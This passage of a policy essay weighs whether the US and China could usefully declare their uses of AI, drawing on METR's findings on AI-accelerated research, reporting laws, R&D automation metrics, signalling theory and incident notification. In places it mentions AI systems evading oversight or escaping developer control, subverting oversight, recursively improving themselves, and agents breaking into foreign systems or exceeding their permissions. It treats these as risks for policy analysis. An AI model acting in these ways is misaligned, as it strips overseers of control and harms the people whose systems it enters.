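The calculation leaves out experiments, which use chips that the extra AI researchers would have to share. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested how far research labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. One of their models found that the two are substitutes, which would allow the feedback loop to continue. The other accounted for how large frontier experiments have become and found that labour and computing power are complements, needed together, which would hold the loop back. The data are too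 limited to settle the question.

METR's new findings are the best independent evidence, but they cover only one company, Anthropic. METR's evaluators saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop the acceleration within 12 months, though they said they were not confident in this view and had changed it several times during the work. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. He reads the report as a sign that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system develops its own successor, could be less than a year away, but he is extrapolating from a short run of data. Anthropic's published estimates of the acceleration rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 times in September to 1.7 in a later system card, and METR's figure was 1.9. METR's figure is higher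 partly because it includes scores from unreleased models, so the rise reflects wider coverage as well as faster progress.

People still do essential parts of the work. METR's interviewees said that AI contributes to research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The evidence therefore supports the claim that research has sped up, mostly because of AI, but it doesn't show whether the speed-up would continue if people were less involved.

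### Who must report internal use, and to whom?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is one of the few laws that mention internal use directly. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

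The law doesn't require companies to report how fast their research is going. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A company could therefore submit a compliant summary without mentioning that its models had doubled the pace of its research. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and no provision gives foreign governments access to them. Even the federal government, which would have to make any declaration to Beijing, has no automatic right to receive them.

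The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research and development before that point. But developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of computing power, so the Commission may know about a model before its release. Under the voluntary code of practice of July 2025, signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most powerful models, and the ability to automate AI research is among the features they should consider. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers could fall outside both the Act and the code.

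The Act requires the AI Office to keep information confidential, but Article 78 lets the Commission exchange such information with regulators in foreign countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. No such arrangement with China is known, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the code. China's rules on public AI services do not cover internal research.

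Neither the United States nor China could therefore rely on its own reporting laws to get the figures needed for a declaration on internal use. Each government would have to ask its companies for them before making one.

### Where the standard indicators come from

Governments would also need an agreed measure. Anthropic took its levels of automation from Epoch AI, and OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch's list of research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. The shared source makes their figures a little easier to compare, but Anthropic measures how much of the work AI leads, while OpenAI mostly measures how much and how well researchers use agents.

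*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest list of indicators, with 14 proposed metrics. Some track how far automation has gone, and others how fast AI improves and whether people can still oversee the process. Four of its five authors wrote it at or for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and they based their account of what AI researchers do on a 2024 study by David Owen of Epoch. They stress that no single metric is reliable alone. For example, growing use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if the number of defects in its work were also growing.

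For governments, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. They name four promising metrics, and the table applies these to a rival state.

| Indicator | What a rival would learn | How it might check |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to research and how much to customers | Partly, from company accounts |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether developers are spending relatively more on chips and AI than on people | Partly, from company accounts |
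| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still decide what to train and release | Interviews, whistleblowers |
| Incidents in which AI subverts oversight | How well developers control their own systems | Only where an incident reaches someone else's network |

Chan and colleagues wrote for companies and their own governments, and they don't suggest sending the figures to a rival. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also argues for better indicators at home. It notes that public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and that it may be difficult to detect an extreme acceleration in advance or to rule one out.

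*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of these metrics would trigger limits. OpenAI wants a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other developers to reproduce its measurements and third parties to validate them. Neither proposal would require a company to slow down at any particular figure.

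### What disclosure could calm

A government that knows nothing about a rival's laboratories has to guess how much AI is speeding up their research, and a cautious government will guess high. If Chinese officials heard only that American staff felt twelve times as productive, they might conclude that the United States was months from a decisive lead. METR's independently disclosed estimate of about two times, with people still steering the research, is also alarming, but much less so.

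Regular disclosure would also give warning. A rival that has seen an index rise from under 1% to 26% in six months has some time to react before the work reaches AL5, at least if the trend continues gradually and the company keeps publishing. American companies now publish these figures for everyone, and no Chinese developer is known to publish a comparable one, so an exchange between governments would at least give Washington something in return.

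Agreements to slow down would also need such measures. In June, Anthropic called for a way for leading laboratories in several countries to slow or pause together and verify that the others had done so, because a pause by one would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Each government would then want to know whether a rival that had stopped large training runs was still using its existing models to prepare the next run.

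### What disclosure could provoke

The most direct objection to disclosure is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If that objection applies between American companies, it applies more strongly between the United States and China.

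His argument applies better to disclosing methods than to disclosing totals. METR published the headline figure without the methods, and a state could do the same. But a rival would still learn from the total that internal use is very valuable, and a government that had been hesitating might then fund its own laboratories to catch up. Katzke and Futerman's argument for mutual restraint depends most on the payoff from racing alone, and such news raises that payoff.

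A declaration might also invite an attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, set out the logic in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state that sees a rival bidding for sole dominance in AI to sabotage the project, because waiting could leave it at the rival's mercy. The state might begin with spying, move to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and end with strikes on power plants or data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

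The most feared development in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves at great speed. This is internal use at AL5. A state that honestly declared its research to be approaching that level would be telling its rival that the moment for sabotage was near. A government that takes MAIM seriously would therefore be tempted to under-report, and its rival, expecting this, would discount a low figure.

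Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. They want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, and they suggest AI-assisted inspections that would protect confidential information. If a rival can see that a laboratory is not attempting a recursion, it has less reason to attack. In 2025 the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that threats of sabotage would deter the way nuclear retaliation does. If they are right, disclosure carries less risk of a strike, but there is also less to gain from removing a rival's motive for one.

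Both arguments assume that a government would notice the dangerous moment. The recent acceleration at Anthropic became clear only from the scores of models that nobody outside the company could use, and only after eleven weeks of privileged access. Without disclosure, a state following the MAIM logic would have to rely on rumours, leaks and public benchmarks to decide whether to attack. That seems more dangerous than disclosing a coarse figure, provided the disclosure leaves out site locations, which would mainly help a saboteur. It would probably be better to disclose a broad range for the pace of research, and to give notice when a developer starts letting AI carry out whole research projects without a person in the loop.

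### Could a rival check the share of computing power?

The share of computing power that goes to internal work is an attractive indicator because it is a single number that doesn't reveal any methods. Outsiders can sometimes estimate it. Epoch's Josh You estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Auditors check the spending behind such figures when a developer is listed on a stock exchange. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and included research computing costs in their prospectuses. DeepSeek is private, and Alibaba doesn't separate out the figures a rival would need.

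Checking from the building is much harder. Methods that tell training from inference would not help, because an agent that writes code for the developer's own researchers runs on inference, just as a hospital's queries do. Outgoing traffic is also a poor guide to how much computing was used, because a model may write thousands of words of hidden reasoning before it sends a customer one sentence. The checking state therefore could not reliably use traffic to estimate how many of the 18,000 chips that answer queries at Eastport served customers, and attribute the rest to internal use.

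Inspectors could re-run a random sample of recorded requests in a trusted facility and label each one as internal or external. But the internal records contain the developer's unreleased code and experimental results, which a rival should not have under McCandlish's roadmap argument. The rival would therefore have to let a sealed machine label the requests and accept its totals.

An accurate figure for the share of chips running internal agents could also fail to reveal the acceleration a rival fears. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a government watching only the size of training runs would have seen nothing unusual while the pace of progress doubled. The share of chips running agents might have risen, but many companies are using more agents, and a rise would not show whether the agents were helping.

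OpenAI's figures show a similar problem with pauses. After it restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement-learning runs on models of that class fell by another 59.2% within a week. Runs on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the fall, so the total across the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. A rival that saw only the total would not have noticed the restriction. A government that wanted credit for holding back its most capable models would have to disclose which class of model the chips were used for, and a rival would find that harder to check than the total.

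Evaluators with access like METR's could check more than any meter could, and Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A rival government would still have reason to doubt these evaluators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work but accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates. METR is also American, and the company under review had the right to redact. Beijing would probably want an evaluator that it chose or that both governments approved. Anthropic's researchers would be as unwilling to open their files to that person as the officers in hall 2 would be.

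## Would knowing a rival's declared uses reassure a government?

A minister who receives a declaration of a rival's AI uses already has an opinion of that government. The declaration should change that opinion only if a government with something to hide would have been less likely to send it.

### Statements a hostile state would rather not make

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be useful between people who want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane, for example, both benefit from signalling honestly which way they will pull over. It is much less useful between an attacker and its target, because the attacker would send the same reassuring message as a peaceful neighbour. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It moved no missiles as a result,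 and NATO governments mostly disregarded the promise.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a signal reassures when it requires a sacrifice that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to make. His main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to invade West Germany would have wanted those divisions, so Western governments had a reason to believe him. But if the sacrifice is too great, peaceful states won't make it either, and nobody learns anything. At Eastport, letting foreign engineers read the analysts' prompts in hall 2 would be very convincing, but even a government with purely defensive aims would refuse.

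In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Charles Glaser applies similar reasoning to Jervis's point about defensive weapons. Buying them, or accepting limits on offensive ones, is informative because a greedy state would lose more by it than a state that wants only security. But the security-seeking state must also consider its own safety, since restraint may leave it exposed if its rival is greedy. For AI, deleting every copy of Heron-3 that no longer refuses cyber requests would be a comparable gesture. An attacker would lose a lot by this, but so would defenders who use those copies to find flaws in their own networks.

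A use declaration gives up no weapons, so a liar pays only if someone catches the lie. A hostile state therefore gains by filing a false declaration when

benefit of the lie > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

Without checks, a state risks almost nothing by lying about how it uses AI. The risk can also be small when the checks are good, because some states don't mind exposure for long. Russia said in February 2022 that some of its troops were going home. Its invasion nine days later exposed the lie, but Russia suffered no additional consequences for lying.

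### The minister's estimate

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 30% chance that her rival is hostile, meaning that it is preparing to use its models to harm her country. She assumes that a benign state would always file a benign declaration and that a hostile one would do so 95% of the time. After receiving the Eastport declaration, she should estimate the chance of hostility at

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) = 0.285 ÷ 0.985, or about 29%.

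She has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that checks catch 60% of false declarations and that this one has passed. Only 40% of the false ones survive, so the estimate becomes

(0.285 × 0.40) ÷ (0.285 × 0.40 + 0.70) = 0.114 ÷ 0.814, or about 14%.

All these numbers are invented, and no existing method is known to catch 60% of false statements about purpose.

The fall from 29% to 14% matters only if it changes what she would do. Suppose putting her network defenders on alert costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if the rival is hostile. The alert is then worth paying for when the chance of hostility is above 20%, so she would order it after an unchecked declaration (29%) and call it off after a checked one (14%).

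Checks might also deter some liars. If only half of hostile states filed declarations, the estimate after a passed check would be about 8%. The calculation ignores false alarms, which would matter most to a state that failed. If one honest declaration in ten failed by mistake, passing would still lower the estimate to about 15%, but failing would raise it only to 71%, and the minister would have to decide whether to accuse the state on those odds.

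The least realistic assumption is that benign states always file. Some would refuse for fear of what a rival might do with the information, as Coe and Vaynman argue Iraq did with weapons inspectors. Suppose one benign state in five refuses, while hostile states still file 95% of the time because an innocent-looking form is good cover. An unchecked declaration would then raise the minister's estimate of the chance that the rival is hostile from 30% to about 34%, and a refusal would lower it to about 10%. The result depends entirely on those numbers, but it isn't absurd, since the Soviet Union filed its yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention while it ran a secret weapons programme, and many harmless countries filed nothing.

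### If the feared use is exempt, or begins tomorrow

A hostile state doesn't need to lie if the declaration form exempts the uses its rival fears, as most national laws now do. It can truthfully declare its hospitals' use of AI and omit its cyber unit's, and no check on the entries will reveal the omission. The table shows how the estimate changes if some hostile states can do all their preparation under such an exemption, while the others behave as before and the checks still catch 60% of false declarations.

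| Share of hostile states that can use the exemption | Estimate after a passed check | Alert worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | No |
| Half | 23% | Yes |
| All | 30% | Yes |

With an exemption this wide, better inspection would not help. Even perfect inspection would leave the estimate at about 18% in the middle row and 30% in the last.

An accurate declaration can fail in the same way if the state can switch quickly. A state may truthfully declare that it is training analysts for defensive work while planning to use them against a foreign grid next spring. It will pass every check until it switches, and if the warning margin is negative, it will finish before the minister can respond. For her purposes, that state belongs in the last row of the table, even though its form has no exemptions.

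A rival that is benign today may turn hostile if its government falls or a crisis begins. If a benign state had a 2% chance of turning hostile each month, and hostile states never changed back, a 14% chance that the rival was hostile on the day of the check would rise above 30% in the eleventh month. The specimen entries are valid for a year, so the minister would be about as worried by the time she received the next declaration as she had been before the first.

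### The modest case

Lonergan's aim for such measures is much more modest than revealing intentions. In her account, both governments want the military advantages of AI, such as better intelligence and faster targeting, but also worry about how AI might affect a crisis, especially decisions about nuclear weapons. They can act on this shared worry without settling their rivalry, and even non-binding steps could lower the risk of an escalation that neither wants.

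Cheap talk may work when a military AI system malfunctions, because the government responsible wants its rival to know that it was a malfunction, and the rival wants to know too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes confidence-building measures as tools for states that share an interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. CNAS (2026) also writes that talks on military AI could "at best" keep AI from setting off crises and help leaders stop a crisis from escalating.

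Missile tests show the limits of this kind of reassurance. China notified Washington before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice because it made a misreading less likely. But Americans still did not know why China was enlarging its nuclear force. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), another Chinese test in July 2026 drew attention to the same uncertainty. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless thinks that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than agreements on either alone. It has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.

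One objection to modest measures is that they tend to disappear when relations are worst. Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. Supporters can fairly answer that losing a channel leaves the two sides little worse off than if they had never had one. But if a government had relied on regular declarations and they suddenly stopped, it might mistake a rival's protest for a warning of attack.

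### How demands for proof feed on themselves

*Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, looks at what happens when governments ask for more than statements. Its example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed size. Operators would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories.

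He thinks that improving one part of such a system can make another part worse. A state that fears its rival will infer secrets from the data hands over less of it. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. Better analysis helps less than one might hope, because the software that spots a hidden training run can also work out from harmless-looking totals how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The rival can also store the data and examine it years later with better tools.

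In Daley's view, how much proof is enough is a political decision. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

The minister's arithmetic has the same weakness. Checks that catch 60% of false declarations bring her estimate to 14%. They would have to catch 87% to bring it to 5%, and about 97.5% to bring it to 1%. A legislator who disliked the agreement could insist on 1% and truthfully call it unverifiable if the checks fell short of that standard.

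Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitors should be able to separate the fact they need from everything else they might learn, and the inspected state should be able to audit what they collected. This may be possible for the size of a training run, which is one number. It seems much harder for hall 2, because the minister needs to know what the analysts are doing and her rival wants to keep that secret. Use declarations would therefore probably fall into Daley's loop sooner than the training declarations he had in mind, except for civilian entries such as the hospital's.

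He also suggests that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this with seismic monitoring for about two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, though he thinks AI can't wait that long. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But someone would still have to see the warning signs, so the pact would still depend on how much each side lets the other observe. Governments could avoid the loop by never asking for proof, as Lonergan's non-binding measures allow, but the minister would then be left at about 29%.

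### The objection that China would exploit any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. They argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. One is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese ones ignored it. The other is that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else.

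Dodge and Hochberg's evidence is mostly historical. Germany broke the Versailles Treaty, and the other parties knew but did little about it. The Soviet Union had a poor record of keeping its agreements. They also think arms control has limited what the United States could learn about the weapons concerned, while a rival that cheated learned more. They consider AI a harder case still, because one model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign within hours, with no change that an inspector would notice. By their own account, an AI model largely wrote the section containing that example, but it fairly describes the difficulty at Eastport. They would have the United States deny China chips, cloud services, software and talent instead.

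Much of this is an argument against limits, which a use declaration does not impose. China could not use one to slow American laboratories while its own caught up. The worry about unequal honesty still applies. If Washington's entries were true and Beijing's were false, Beijing would learn where American models run while Washington was misled. Starting with a few entries that both sides could check would reduce that risk, but it would leave out most of what either side fears.

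The claim that China seeks agreements in order to break them is weaker than it looks. A government with that aim would probably sign whatever was on offer, but China joined neither the 2024 Seoul blueprint nor the 2026 A Coruña declaration on military AI. This is only modest evidence, because both were non-binding and the United States did not sign the A Coruña declaration either.

Former American officials see an advantage in talking that the article overlooks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing. She says Washington learns from talks where China is going with AI and what succeeds or fails there, and that without them the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This answers Dodge and Hochberg, but it would also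 confirm the fear that drives Daley's loop, and it was published in a Hong Kong newspaper that Chinese officials can read. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute, a research body in Tokyo, replies more simply that the Americans and the Soviets had no trust at all, yet agreed on many confidence-building measures and worked together to eradicate smallpox.

People who agree with Dodge and Hochberg might start with a 90% estimate of hostility instead of 30%. A declaration that passed the same checks would lower that estimate only to 77%, and the alert would stay on. But they should also expect the checks to expose the rival about half the time (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 51%). So someone who is sure that China will cheat has good reason to want checked declarations, unless, like Dodge and Hochberg, they think the checks can't work.

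### What Beijing says

China's 2021 position paper on military AI warns of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the loss of strategic trust, in a passage that Lonergan quotes. It also urges major countries not to seek absolute military advantage. China's readout of the November 2026 Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China does not offer in either document to say who uses which model.

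China's record on nuclear weapons gives a better idea of what it might offer. Its officials have long argued that openness about intentions and policy matters more than openness about numbers, and they point to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. American officials answer that Beijing could drop the promise without notice. For decades the promise was easier to believe because China was thought to keep most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so a surprise attack would have needed preparations that others might see. The Pentagon now reports that China has loaded missiles into many of its new silos, which weakens that evidence even if its policy is unchanged. Declaring how it uses AI would fit Beijing's preference for stating intentions better than exchanging test results would, but the same preference would probably lead it to omit the places and numbers others would need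 to check the declaration.

State media go further than the official texts. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary and not a government statement, argues that Washington could use the language of arms control to write its technological lead into international rules. Dodge and Hochberg have nearly the same worry in reverse, so sceptics on each side expect the other to benefit. The commentary suggests starting with incident reporting and tests of whether AI agents exceed their permissions. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an essay by a Tsinghua University expert, says that any confidence-building measure between the two countries will require efforts to move beyond the security dilemma. That may be too much to ask for first, since states invented such measures to live with the dilemma.

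American advocates can reply that declaring uses would not lock any country into its current position. Beijing would still have reason to hesitate, because Washington restricts chip sales to Chinese military users. If China declared that an army unit runs a model in a named data centre, the US Commerce Department would know where to look for restricted chips. Washington could promise not to use declarations to enforce its export controls, but that promise, too, would be easy to make and would not bind it.

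### Evidence from simulations and surveys

Reassurance can also fail because the two sides interpret the same act differently. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a closed-door simulation from the 2010s, funded by the US military, in which American and Chinese teams played out a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to show restraint. This alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now ideally placed to attack and harder to hit. This was only one move in one game, but it shows that the minister's calculation depends on her assumption that a benign state was at least as likely as a hostile one to send the signal. The Chinese players assumed that a hostile state was more likely to send it.

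A government might cause the same problem by trying to make its declaration clearer. Suppose it moved the Network Defence Wing's chips out of Eastport to a separate, guarded site so that nobody could confuse them with the hospital's. The minister might think the government was protecting its cyber unit in preparation for a war.

Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested reactions to costly signals more systematically in *The Price of Peace* (2020), using two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who became more trusting after learning of costly concessions were mostly those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. Ministers, unlike voters, have intelligence reports and advisers. But if officials react similarly, the 30% minister would move and the 90% minister would hardly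 move, even less than the arithmetic implies.

The delegates who scored confidence-building measures for UNIDIR in 2024 were closer to real decision-makers. According to Puscas, regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that might escalate scored 3.5 out of 4 for impact and 3.4 for political acceptability. Talks to clarify AI uses other than weapons scored 3.4 and 3.3. This is mildly encouraging for use declarations, but the delegates were predicting effects in general, not reporting whether anything had changed their own view of a rival.

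Other exercises look for ideas. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop that put AI company staff, officials, military officers and scholars into a scenario where the United States and China were close to war. The organisers asked which guardrails could stop autonomous systems from making the crisis worse. That is a sensible way to generate proposals, but testing whether a declaration reassures anyone would take a different design, in which some players receive a declaration and others do not.

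### What declarations add to other measures

A minister might fear a surprise attack, an accident, or a research lead that grows until her country can't catch up. A rival's declaration of how it uses AI does little by itself to address any of these fears, but it does more when combined with other measures.

| Added to a use declaration | Surprise attack | Accident | Widening lead |
|---|---|---|---|
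| Incident notification | Very little | Early warning, and a known unit to ask about | Nothing |
| Capability tests | Shows how much harm a false entry could hide | Shows which failures to expect | Shows the gap on the day of the test |
| Monitoring of computing power | Could reveal large undeclared work, but not a small cyber unit | Little | Notice of large training runs |

Incident notification is the most natural addition to declared uses, and the US and Chinese governments have already agreed to a channel for it. An article in Lawfare recommends two Cold War models, the 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, in which Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each country would first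 need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He thinks a likely example is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in the other country.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents from deliberate attacks in the same article, but the victim often can't tell which has happened. Suppose the minister finds an intruder in a ministry's network and thinks it equally likely to be there deliberately or by accident. Her rival calls to say that one of its agents strayed. A government running a real operation would say the same, so the call barely changes her estimate. Now suppose the caller also hands over the passwords the agent took and a list of the back doors it left, which would ruin a real operation. If nine in ten governments that had a genuine accident would do this, and one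 in ten running a secret operation would, her estimate that the intrusion was deliberate falls from 50% to 10%. A careful spy could give up one route and keep another, so the true figure would be higher. The earlier declaration helps because she can compare the agent's route with what the unit was supposed to be doing.

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make AI crises less likely from measures that limit the damage once a crisis has begun. Notification mostly limits damage. A government that wants to attack will not give notice, so notification does not protect against a surprise attack.

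Capability tests can change the minister's estimate of how much damage she risks. If tests showed that Heron-3 could do at most $20 million of damage, her $10 million alert would be worth its cost only above a 50% chance of hostility, and she could relax without any declaration. If they showed that it could do $100 million, the alert would be worth its cost above 10%, so a checked declaration that left her estimate of hostility at 14% would no longer be enough to reassure her. A second check that caught half of the lies the first one missed would lower that estimate to about 8%, but only if the two checks were independent. If both relied on the same operator's logs, both would miss any server left out of those logs.

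Monitoring computing power addresses the fear of a widening lead, which a list of users does little to ease. Under Daley's agreement, each government would know before the other began a very large training run. He admits that this warning is imperfect, since models can gain abilities without a new run by reasoning for longer, and the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. A declaration of internal use would cover some of what his agreement leaves out.

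Daley also thinks that states will agree to such warnings only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting one. A leading government that did expect this would lose by giving notice. Public statements on both sides suggest that this condition may not hold. Trump talks of winning, and China's current five-year plan includes the goal to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".
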